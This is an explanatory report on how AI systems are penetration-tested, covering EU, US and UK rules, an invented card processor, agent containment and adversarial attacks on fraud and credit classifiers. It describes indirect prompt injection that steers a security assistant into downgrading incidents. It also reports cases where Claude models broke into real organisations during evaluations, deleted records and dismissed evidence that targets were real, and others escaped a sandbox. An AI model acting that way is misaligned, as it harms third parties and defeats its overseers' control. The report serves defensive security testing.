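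Many of the systems that people most often try to spoof will remain outside Article 15 even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud. It includes systems that pick a face out of a crowd but exempts those that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a bank's selfie check. An ordinary customer service chatbot isn't on the list, and the rules for cars come mainly from separate legislation on vehicle approval. The exceptions make some sense if the aim is to protect people from being wrongly judged by a machine, but they leave out systems whose purpose is to stop impostors and thieves. Large financial firms may still have to include such systems in DORA's threat-led tests if those systems support a critical function.

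### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 does require developers to attack some models. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

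The purpose of the tests limits their value to a company that uses the model. The developer's testers will want to know, for example, whether the model would help someone make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. They have no reason to check whether a particular bank's assistant would reveal a customer's balance, and they couldn't check this without the bank's instructions and databases. The bank can read the developer's published results, but it still has to test its own system.

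The Act lets developers use their own employees as testers, but companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine the model as well. A company may do without independent evaluators if, for the risk in question, the model is similar to or at least as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception may prove important because few organisations have the staff and equipment for such work.

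Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Non-signatories must still conduct adversarial testing, but the Code doesn't oblige them to bring in outside evaluators.

### Audits and disclosure in the United States

The US has no general federal requirement to test AI systems by attacking them. The closest it came was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed the government to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their red teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

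Two state laws cover the same group of developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not prescribe a particular attack or an outside tester, but a developer breaks it if its framework promises that outsiders will attack each model and they then don't. This could encourage developers to keep their promises, but also to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach, comes into force on 1 January 2027.

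Other laws require audits, which people sometimes mistake for security tests. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to select candidates must have had it audited for bias by an independent auditor within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups, but doesn't test whether a doctored CV can fool it. A hiring tool could therefore pass the audit and still recommend any applicant who hides the right sentence in white text on their CV.

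California's privacy regulations come a little closer to requiring attacks on AI systems. They require certain businesses to undergo annual cybersecurity audits, in which the auditor considers penetration testing where it is relevant to the business. The first reports are due in April 2028. But confirming that a firm ordered a test is different from carrying one out, and the regulations do not direct the firm's testers to attack a model.

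Financial firms licensed by New York's Department of Financial Services must have their information systems penetration-tested at least once a year, from inside and outside, by a qualified employee or contractor. An AI system is plainly part of a firm's information systems, but, much as with PCI DSS, the rule leaves open whether the tester should try to deceive it. When the department published guidance on AI and cybersecurity in October 2024, it stressed that the guidance imposed no new requirements.

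### Voluntary testing in the UK

The UK has no AI statute that requires attack testing. Its data protection law requires organisations to test their security measures regularly, where appropriate to the risk, and this includes the security of AI systems that handle personal data. Organisations can choose how to test. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release, but does so by agreement with the developers.

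The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary. A developer that follows it must include security testing in its assessment of every model or system it releases, and the company that operates the system must test it again before putting it into use. The Code also recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI, which neither PCI DSS nor the AI Act explicitly calls for. Firms can start with MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which are among the references in the government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

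### The rules side by side

| Rule | Systems covered | Test required | Independence of the tester | Frequency | Legal force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS Requirement 11.4 | The CDE and critical systems, including any AI among them | Penetration test of networks and applications; model behaviour not mentioned | Employee or outsider, independent of those who manage the system | Every 12 months and after significant changes | Binding by contract |
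| PCI AI principles | AI in payment environments | Validation; penetration testing not mentioned | No rule | Before and throughout deployment | Guidance, apart from the existing duty to meet PCI standards |
| PCI *Security Considerations for AI Systems* | AI in payment environments | Adversarial testing of safeguards | No binding rule | Before extensive functional testing, with later revalidation | Guidance |
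| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Resilience to attack; no particular attack test | Providers mostly assess themselves | Testing before sale, under Article 9 | Not yet in force; December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing | Developer's own staff allowed | No fixed interval | Binding since August 2025 |
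| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, including by outsiders | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Before release, with later updates | Voluntary |
| California's frontier AI act | Large developers' frontier models | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | Developer discloses the role of outsiders | Set by the framework | Binding since January 2026 |
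| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers' frontier models | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | From January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools | Bias audit; no attack | Independent auditor | Every year | Binding |
| New York financial services rules | Licensed firms' information systems | Penetration test; model behaviour not mentioned | Qualified employee or contractor | At least every year | Binding |
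| UK AI Cyber Security Code | AI systems in general | Security testing | Independent testers recommended | Before release and before use | Voluntary |

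## Setting the scope and deciding what counts as a successful attack

Testers who attack an ordinary network can usually prove that they succeeded by logging in as an administrator or reading a file they had no right to see. An attacker who deceives a model may do neither. An impostor at a bank's face check, for example, looks into the camera just as the bank asks, and a tester who did the same would have no such evidence. The buyer and the testers therefore have to agree beforehand on what an attacker must not be able to make the system do.

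### Penetration without a break-in

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes defining penetration of an AI system as feasibly inducing behaviour that violates one or more operational objectives under an explicit threat model. An operational objective is an outcome the system must preserve even under attack, such as not admitting an impostor. The threat model states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can access and what they want. The behaviour can be anything that a learned model materially shapes, from a classification to a summary that leads an employee to ignore an alarm.

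An error counts as a penetration only if an attacker with realistic means caused it and it defeated one of the owner's objectives. Penetration testers are not looking for errors that occur because an input is ambiguous, the world has changed since the model's training, or the developer calibrated the model badly. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours has made an ordinary error. A stranger would penetrate the chatbot by getting it to send him that customer's address, provided that the owner's objectives include keeping addresses private.

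The word "feasibly" excludes attacks that the assumed attacker could not carry out. Testers may alter the model's parameters if the threat model describes an attacker who has broken into the firm's parameter storage, but not if the attacker has only a customer's access.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend a six-step workflow, in which the first four steps come before any attack. The owner starts by defining the objectives precisely enough to test. For example, an objective could require the assistant to cite an approved policy whenever it recommends a regulated decision, because "the assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. The testers then map the behaviour each objective depends on. They look beyond the model's immediate output because a later control may catch a bad answer, while a small distortion may do serious harm once an employee relies on it.

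Third, the testers identify how the assumed attacker could influence this behaviour. A member of the public can upload a file, an insider can edit the knowledge base, and someone near a sensor can change the lighting. An outsider can also use indirect prompt injection. Fourth, the parties turn each objective into failure criteria, which specify what observable behaviour will count as a violation and how severe that violation would be.

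Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate these steps with an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where a firm's analysts watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up threat reports, recommends a severity rating for each incident and can update the analysts' tickets. A person must approve any destructive action. The objective is that the assistant must not downgrade, close or fail to escalate a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

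The attacker in this example is an outsider with no login, who cannot see the assistant's instructions or change the model. But he can write the text in his own file names, web pages and email headers, which the assistant reads when it investigates his intrusion. He plants instructions there telling automated systems to treat the alerts as false positives. The testers first run the alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant would normally escalate it, then run it repeatedly with the text in place. The attack succeeds if the assistant downgrades the incident, omits important evidence from its summary or recommends closing the case, even though the attacker has not touched a server or stolen a password. A minor wording error in the summary does not count as a success.

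The objective forbids closing a case without an analyst's confirmation, but one of these criteria goes further and counts a recommendation to close it as a failure, even though the analyst might reject it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow for this by including behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure. A buyer would still have to decide, preferably before seeing the results, how misleading a recommendation must be to count.

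Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer a framework and an illustration but did not test their method on a real assistant, so there is no evidence yet that testers who follow the steps find more than those who don't.

### Whether the definition is too wide

One might object that deceiving a model is fraud or misuse, and that "penetration" should keep its older meaning. A shoplifter who swaps two price labels, for example, deceives the cashier but does not break into the till. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, mostly follows the older usage. It treats "pentesting" as conventional security testing and puts attacks on a model under AI red teaming. But it also recommends including prompt injection in penetration tests of agents, so OWASP does not use the term consistently.

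The wider definition helps buyers because a seller who attacks only the servers cannot claim to have met it. Its conditions also exclude most trivial results, such as provoking a chatbot into an odd but harmless answer.

A better objection is that the owner chooses the objectives, so a firm that lists very few becomes hard to penetrate by definition. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives depend on context and are partly value judgements, and they list how to specify objectives as an open research question. Testers can reduce the problem by proposing objectives based on past incidents and by reporting harmful behaviour that the agreed objectives don't cover.

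The definition is also too narrow in one respect. Taken literally, it excludes a thief who copies a customer database without affecting the model, because he has not induced any model-driven behaviour. Yet Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe conventional penetration as a special case of the definition. A contract can avoid this gap by counting as success either unauthorised access, as in any other penetration test, or induced behaviour that violates an objective. This fits the paper's conclusion that testers should look for both.

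### An invented card processor

Suppose, for example, that a card processor handles payments for small online shops and issues prepaid cards to the public. Its fraud model scores every purchase and blocks the card if the score is too high. When someone opens an account, a face check compares a selfie video with the photograph on an identity document and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. A customer-support agent built on a language model answers messages, looks up payments, sends emails and can refund up to £50 without an employee's approval.

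| System | Objective | Threat model | Failure criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-scoring model | On at least 95 of every 100 stolen cards, the model blocks the card before more than £300 of purchases go through | A criminal with stolen card details who chooses the shop, amount and time of each purchase, sees only approvals and refusals, and wants goods to resell | More than £300 goes through on more than 5 of 100 test cards |
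| Face check | Nobody opens an account in another person's name | An impostor with a copy of the victim's identity document, the victim's pictures and videos from social media, and full control of his own phone, who wants an account for stolen money | The processor opens one account for a tester who poses as a volunteer |
| Customer-support agent | The agent does not give one customer's payment records to anyone else | A person with an ordinary customer account and no employee login, who can send messages and attachments and wants another customer's records | Any record from a second test account reaches the tester, in any attempt |

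The fraud criterion tolerates some failures because no fraud model catches everything, and a model strict enough to catch nearly all fraud would block many honest customers. Error and penetration are also hard to separate here, because everyone who uses a stolen card is an attacker, including the many who make no effort to deceive the model. The testers should therefore make purchases with some of the cards without any disguise, as a baseline. If the model misses those purchases as often as the disguised ones, the model is weak and the disguise made no difference.

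For the face check, opening a single account counts as a successful attack. Getting the model to accept the video is not enough, because an employee may review the application afterwards and reject it. The threat model gives the impostor "full control of his own phone", which allows camera-feed injection, in which he feeds false images into the system behind the camera. A threat model that gave him only an ordinary phone would exclude this whole class of attack, and the processor might pass the test without learning anything about it.

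The support agent's criterion is just as strict, but OWASP would allow the processor more discretion. Under its guide, a test fails if the owner finds the harm unacceptably severe given how likely the attack is. The system may still pass if the attack raises an alert and the response is quick enough. This is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude, but less suitable for payment records, because a fast response cannot undo their disclosure.

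### What the buyer has to decide

PCI guidance on scope starts from the systems that hold card data or connect to systems that do. An AI test still needs a list of such systems. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, the authorisation must also specify which behaviours the testers may challenge and how. It should settle whether they may plant instructions, change documents that the system retrieves, manipulate sensors, create fake support tickets, poison test data or trigger the system's tools.

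The buyer can order an attack on the model alone or on the whole system. Testing the model alone is cheaper and easier to repeat, and it may reveal a weakness that a filter hides, but it cannot show whether the processor's objectives are met. OWASP advises testers to attack through the system's own interface, so that they encounter the same filters as a real attacker, and to use the production model version, instructions, tools and permissions. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety, has separate steps for attacks with individual prompts and attacks on the entire system.

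OWASP also recommends testing some controls without the model, by sending forbidden requests straight to the component that should reject them. For example, testers could ask the processor's payment service for a £500 refund in the agent's name. If the service issues the refund, the £50 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and a hostile message may be enough to override it.

Deciding how much to tell the testers is harder than in a network test. The PCI Security Standards Council prefers informed testers because they waste less time, and the same reasoning applies to models. But a tester who knows the fraud model's parameters might find an attack that no criminal could have worked out, which would put it outside the threat model. The processor can give the testers full information and ask them to repeat each successful attack using only what the assumed criminal would have. If they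 can't repeat it, the processor should still keep the finding, since an employee could leak the parameters later.

The parties also need to agree on a query budget, the number of inputs the testers may send. A test that ends after fifty inputs would reveal little about what a patient attacker could do, even though evading a classifier typically takes fewer than a thousand. The right budget depends on what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. A criminal loses a stolen card when the fraud model blocks it, but somebody with a free account can keep sending messages to a chatbot. If the processor limits the number of attempts per account, the testers should find out how easily an attacker can open another.

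Testers can safely do more to a copy than to a live system, but the copy has to behave like the original. Fraud models often compare a purchase with recent activity on the same card, so a copy without traffic might treat every purchase as unusual. To avoid this, the payment processor could replay old transactions through the copy, with the card numbers replaced. On the live system, each approved purchase may cause a shop to send a real parcel, so the testers would need cards that belong to the processor and shops that have agreed to take part.

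If the processor rents the language model behind its support agent, it can authorise attacks on its own system but not on the supplier's. The supplier's terms may restrict hostile prompts, and its monitoring could lead it to suspend the processor's account during the test, which would also take the live agent offline. Getting the supplier's written consent is safer. Its conditions for consent may depend on the type of access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets conditions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, but does not apply them to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. The normal safeguards include classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity as it happens. The buyer and tester should agree on whether an attack blocked by such a classifier counts as failed.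 It does if the same classifier also protects the live system, though the buyer should know that its security then depends partly on the supplier.

Testing a face check requires faces, and EU and UK law gives special protection to face data that identifies people. The testers should impersonate volunteers who have agreed to this in writing, not customers whose photographs the processor already has. For the support agent test, the processor can create fictitious customers with distinctive records, so that a tester who obtains a record knows immediately whose it is. If a real customer's details appear, the tester should stop and tell the processor. The transcripts also need protection, because they may contain whatever the agent disclosed.

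Some attacks have effects that outlast the test. Suppose the fraud model retrains every week and treats a purchase as honest unless someone reports it. If the testers' purchases got past the model and entered its training data, it would become more likely to approve similar ones, and the testers would have poisoned it by accident. The processor can mark the test purchases and exclude them from training, or suspend retraining until the test ends. It should also save a copy of the model before the test. The support agent might retain hostile text in its memory or in the documents it consults. OWASP recommends checking that deleting a document also removes it from the search index and any temporary copies. Testers should deliberately poison only an isolated copy of a model.

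The parties will probably leave some attacks out because of cost or safety. OWASP wants them to agree on minimum coverage at the start and to report each untested category as a finding. A reader can then tell an attack that failed from one that nobody tried.

### Containing an agent that can act

A fraud model that testers deceive produces a wrong score, but a support agent that they take over may refund real money or email a real customer. The rules of engagement for testing an agent must therefore limit what the agent can do as well as what the testers can do.

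Several incidents in 2026 showed how much harm an agent can do when those limits fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic was measuring how well the models could attack fictional companies, rather than penetration testing Claude itself. The test environments belonged to an outside partner, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither company noticed.

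One model obtained credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security firm, then used that firm's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

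Anthropic revised this account in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which reports a fourth incident, from January, that the original search had missed. It also reports that the model in the database incident downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic had explained that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It now thinks that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models were reckless and too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate, but most of the details so far come from Anthropic.

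On either explanation, an owner should not rely on an agent to notice that it has left the test and stop. Even the model that stopped may have done so by luck, since it continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic re-ran it from various points in the record. Reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic found that its monitors of written reasoning would have missed the malicious software, because they treated the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's reasoning. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.

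In August, Anthropic asked its outside testers to adopt several precautions. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model itself, and the testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that cannot reach its target often looks for another way to finish. The prompt should state which systems are in scope; none of the prompts in the four incidents did. The prompt should also tell the agent not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet. A monitor that has been given the scope should end the run and alert a person if the agent goes beyond it.

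A correctly configured environment can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic now wants testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluations begin, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access in one of its tests, and that model also took unauthorised actions. When a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic intends to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of scope.

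The invented processor's support agent is less dangerous than a model ordered to attack a network, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, but penetration testers are trying to make the agent do harm. They can attack a copy of the agent that sends refunds to a dummy payment service and emails to a mailbox they control, and still see in the logs what it tried to pay or disclose. The copy needs the same permission checks as the live system, or the testers may report an attack that those checks would have blocked.

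Testers need to check the names they use in a test. In one of the July incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. If testers invent a shop, they should give it a web address that the processor owns. The processor also needs someone on duty who can revoke the agent's credentials immediately, since an agent following a tester's hostile instructions may ignore an order to stop.

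## Testing classifiers with altered inputs

After the buyer and the testers agree on what counts as a successful attack, the testers have to find one. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as honest and fraudulent purchases. Finding an input that deceives it can take a very long time if testers alter inputs at random, so they usually speed up the search with the calculations that developers use to train the model, or with educated guesses when they cannot see inside it.

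### The search for a wrong answer

The testers start with an input *x* that the model classifies correctly. They look for a change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible while no feature moves by more than a limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

Here *f* is the model, *y* is the right answer, and L, the loss, measures how far the model's output is from *y*. A developer adjusts the parameters to make the loss small, while an attacker leaves them alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. In research on images, the limit on the change keeps the altered picture looking the same to a person. Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

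To choose δ, the testers calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows for each feature whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every feature moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever makes the error worse.

Suppose the invented card processor's fraud model computes a linear score. It multiplies each of 100 features by a weight of 0.1, adds up the results with a constant, and flags the purchase if the total is above zero. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability of fraud. A purchase with a stolen card scores 0.4, or about 60%, so the model flags it. The testers then lower every feature by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The score falls to −0.1, the probability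 falls to 47.5%, and the purchase goes through. The more features a model has, the smaller each change needs to be, which helps explain why tiny alterations to a photograph with many thousands of pixels can change how a model classifies it.

One step is the best possible attack on a linear score because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent, the repeated form of the attack, takes many short steps instead. It recalculates the gradient after each step and moves the input back within ε of the original if it has gone too far.

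Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used both attacks on models that predict whether a borrower will repay. The repeated attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.1, on features scaled from 0 to 1. They measured the damage by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. In trial runs with a limit of 0.2 and no restriction on which features could move, the one-step attack cut the AUC from about 0.90 to 0.57, little better than guessing. The repeated attack cut it to 0.36, so the model ranked the bad loan above the good one more often than not. When they later restricted the attacks to a few features, both reduced the AUC of a linear model to 0.862, as one would expect if the extra steps add nothing.

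### Attacks without the parameters

Testers need the model's parameters to calculate a gradient. If they can only send inputs and read scores, they can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. For the fraud model, one estimate takes 101 queries: one for the original purchase and one for each feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so this method is impractical for image classifiers. Square Attack doesn't use a gradient. It changes a random group of values, keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction, and tries again.

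Some systems reveal only a decision, such as an approval or a refusal. HopSkipJump, an attack for these systems, starts from an input the model already accepts and gradually moves it towards the one the attacker wants, keeping it just on the accepted side. A decision alone reveals much less per query, so the attack usually needs more queries.

Query attacks also matter to testers with full access, because many fraud models consist of decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no thresholds with no useful gradient. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attacks on fraud and loan models, does not count results from its gradient attack on a tree model as evidence of robustness. A careless tester could run the same attack, see no effect, and report that the model was robust.

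The attacker can also prepare the attack on a substitute model trained on similar data or on answers collected from the target. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered card transactions until a linear fraud model missed them, then tested 36 of these on a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. It missed 34. However, both models had been trained on the same transactions, and a criminal would rarely have the bank's own training data.

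Sometimes an attacker does not have to train a model, because developers reuse public ones. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) cites research that found structurally similar models in over 87% of the Android apps built with one popular machine learning library. The attack in that research worked on all ten apps chosen as representative.

| Attack | What the testers need | Typical effort for one altered input |
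|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | The model's parameters | One gradient calculation, no queries to the live system |
| Repeated gradient | The model's parameters | Roughly 10 to 100 gradient calculations, no queries to the live system |
| Query attack using scores | The score for each input | Hundreds to thousands of queries |
| Query attack using decisions | Only the final decision | Often thousands of queries |
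| Transfer from a substitute | Similar data, a public model, or answers collected from the target | Any queries used to train the substitute, then one for each attempt |

These figures come mostly from work on images, where a failed query has almost no consequences for the attacker. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out that each query by a card thief is itself an attempted fraud, so he may lose the card. He also cannot see many of the features, because the bank calculates them from the history of the card and the payment terminal. But he does not have to keep his changes small. Investigators look only at the most suspicious transactions, so a purchase can be as odd as he likes if the model does not flag it.

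### When the attacker controls only some features

The attack on the linear fraud model assumed that the criminal could change all 100 features. He can choose the shop, the amount and the time, but he cannot change how long ago the bank issued the card or what its owner bought last month. If his choices affect only ten features, moving each by 0.05 lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.35. The fraud probability is still almost 59%, so the model flags the purchase. To avoid this, he would have to move each of the ten features by more than 0.4, more than eight times as far.

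A report that the model "fails when features change by 0.05" is correct for an attacker with access to every feature, but not for the thief in the threat model. The work of Fok and colleagues shows how easy this mistake is to make. Their attack cut the share of frauds that the linear model caught from 92% to 56%, but it did so by changing every feature by 2.2. For the amount, this meant spending 17.53 instead of 19.73. But another 28 features were anonymised mixtures of the original data, and nobody outside the bank could say what purchase, if any, would produce the altered values.

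*CaFA* (2025), a study of attacks on models that read tables of data, describes the same gap for phishing pages and malicious programs. The model reads a list of numbers, but the attacker has to build a page or program that produces those numbers. Many lists that fool the model break the rules of the data and match nothing anyone could build.

Testers can deal with impossible records by discarding them after the attack or by preventing them during it. Zeng and colleagues compared the two on a neural network, with the same limit on the size of the changes. In their loan data, for instance, the monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

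instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. An attack that lowers only the instalment, to $300, produces an impossible loan. Zeng and colleagues therefore recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack. For categories such as card type, they kept the option with the highest value, so that no card was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. In the most realistic version, they also applied a mask, which set the change to zero for any feature the attacker doesn't control.

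| Data | Impossible records discarded afterwards | Records repaired after every step | Repaired, and only the attacker's features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online card payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The numbers are counts of valid records on which the model changed its answer, averaged over three runs. With the loans, the attack changed thousands of answers, but nearly all of them were on loans that could not exist. Testers who discarded those records at the end would have found about four successes and probably called the model safe. An attacker who follows the rules from the start finds thousands of successes on loans that could exist. Restricting the attacker to the features he controls cut the successes from about 94 to about 4 with online card payments, but raised them with the loans. Zeng and colleagues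 attribute the difference to how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. However, they count every changed answer, so some successes may be honest records that the model newly flagged, which would not help a thief.

Deciding what an attacker controls takes judgement. Niewzwaag and colleagues let applicants change their income, debt ratio, loan purpose, postcode and credit card balances. With these limits, gradient attacks lowered the AUC of the three models they tested from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 in trial runs without them. Zeng and colleagues, who used data from the same lender, assume that borrowers cannot alter credit bureau records, which is where card balances normally come from. An applicant can pay off a card before applying, but that is not deception, and a lender might welcome it.

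Limiting what an attacker can see and control does not always protect a classifier. Lunghi and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to choose purchases, rewarding it each time a simulated fraud detector let one through. Against a random forest, 75% of 4,000 attempts succeeded when the program controlled every feature, but only 28% did when it could neither control nor see the histories of the card and the terminal. Under the same restrictions, the success rate against a neural network was 97%, and 80% over the first 300 attempts. The simulation made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the attacker could keep trying new cards and few thieves have 300. But the two models had caught nearly the same share of ordinary frauds, so a payment processor choosing between them would learn something from the attack that ordinary accuracy did not show.

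Some testing tools have built-in assumptions that a buyer should check. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool that offers attacks with and without rules about valid records. It gives less weight to attacks that break the rules, which is sensible, but also to attacks that move a record very far from the original. If a thief has no reason to keep his purchase similar to any other, the lower weight for distant records could make the model look safer than it is. The tool gives both an average over all attacks and a worst case. The worst case is the better guide to security because an attacker will use whichever method works.

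### Attacks on products in use

Altered inputs have caused errors in commercial classifiers as well as laboratory models. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2017) describes attacks on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, whose services trained a classifier on whatever data a customer uploaded. The researchers uploaded pictures of handwritten digits, queried the resulting models, trained substitute models on the answers, and used the substitutes to design the alterations. The hosted models misclassified 84% of the altered pictures at MetaMind, 96% at Amazon and 89% at Google. The researchers did not know which kind of model each service used, but they had supplied the training data themselves. They attacked nobody's live product, so the experiment showed a weakness in the services' methods without harming any customer.

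In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, published a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, which used a machine-learning model to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. They found that the detector was strongly biased towards a particular video game. When they appended text from the game's files to malicious programs, the detector accepted most of those they tried. The added text did not change what the programs did. The researchers did not need the model's gradients, but they did have to obtain a copy of the product and reverse-engineer it.

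The imitation of Proofpoint's email filter, listed in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, dates from the same year and is an example of a substitute model. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the filter wrote its scores into message headers, and anyone who collected enough of them could train a copy and learn from it how to write malicious emails that would score well. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* credits the work to researchers at Silent Break Security.

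CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities, and few of them concern the judgement of a learned model. CVE-2019-20634, which describes a filter that attackers could learn to evade, also shows how poorly the usual severity scale fits such cases. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives a score of 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. After a significant change, PCI DSS requires a firm to fix vulnerabilities found by an external scan if they score 4.0 or higher. This one would have fallen just below that threshold, although an older version of the scale scored it 4.3.

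Independent researchers made all three discoveries, none of them during a penetration test commissioned by the vendor. This is weaker evidence against commissioned testing than it may seem, because researchers publish their findings, while commissioned testers usually report theirs confidentially. However, it does show that the vendors sold these products with weaknesses that outsiders could find without inside help.

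### How a weak attack flatters a model

An attack may fail because of a problem with the attack itself. Fok and colleagues report that the share of frauds caught stopped falling at 56%, however large they made the changes, and suggest that the altered transactions had moved too far from realistic ones. That can't be the reason for a linear model, because its score falls in proportion to ε, so a large enough change must get every fraud through, as the example with 100 features shows. Something else, perhaps a setting in the attack software, must have been limiting the attack. A tester who sees such a plateau should look for the cause before reporting that the model withstands larger changes.

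Even competent attacks differ in strength. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports how image classifiers trained to resist attack performed on the same 1,000 pictures under AutoAttack and under a repeated gradient attack. All the listed classifiers did worse under AutoAttack, typically by two to six percentage points. One model fell from 48.4% under the gradient attack to 42.4% under AutoAttack, behind a model it had beaten, so a buyer who compared the two using only the gradient attack would have chosen the less robust one.

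Differences between attacks can be far larger on financial data. Zeng and colleagues attacked a tree model for detecting card fraud and measured how well it still ranked frauds above legitimate purchases, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Part of the gap may come from the size of the changes, since HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that succeeds instead of keeping changes within a fixed limit. But a tester who used only Square Attack would have reported that the model was fairly robust.

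The most misleading results come from defences that interfere with the test. Suppose the card processor rounds every amount to the nearest £10 before scoring it. The gradient with respect to the amount is now zero almost everywhere, because changing the amount by a penny has no effect. A gradient attack fails because it has no direction to move in, but a thief who spends £84 instead of £86 still gets a lower score. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on such effects. Their adaptive attacks replaced steps such as rounding with a smooth approximation, and averaged over many runs where a defence added randomness. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

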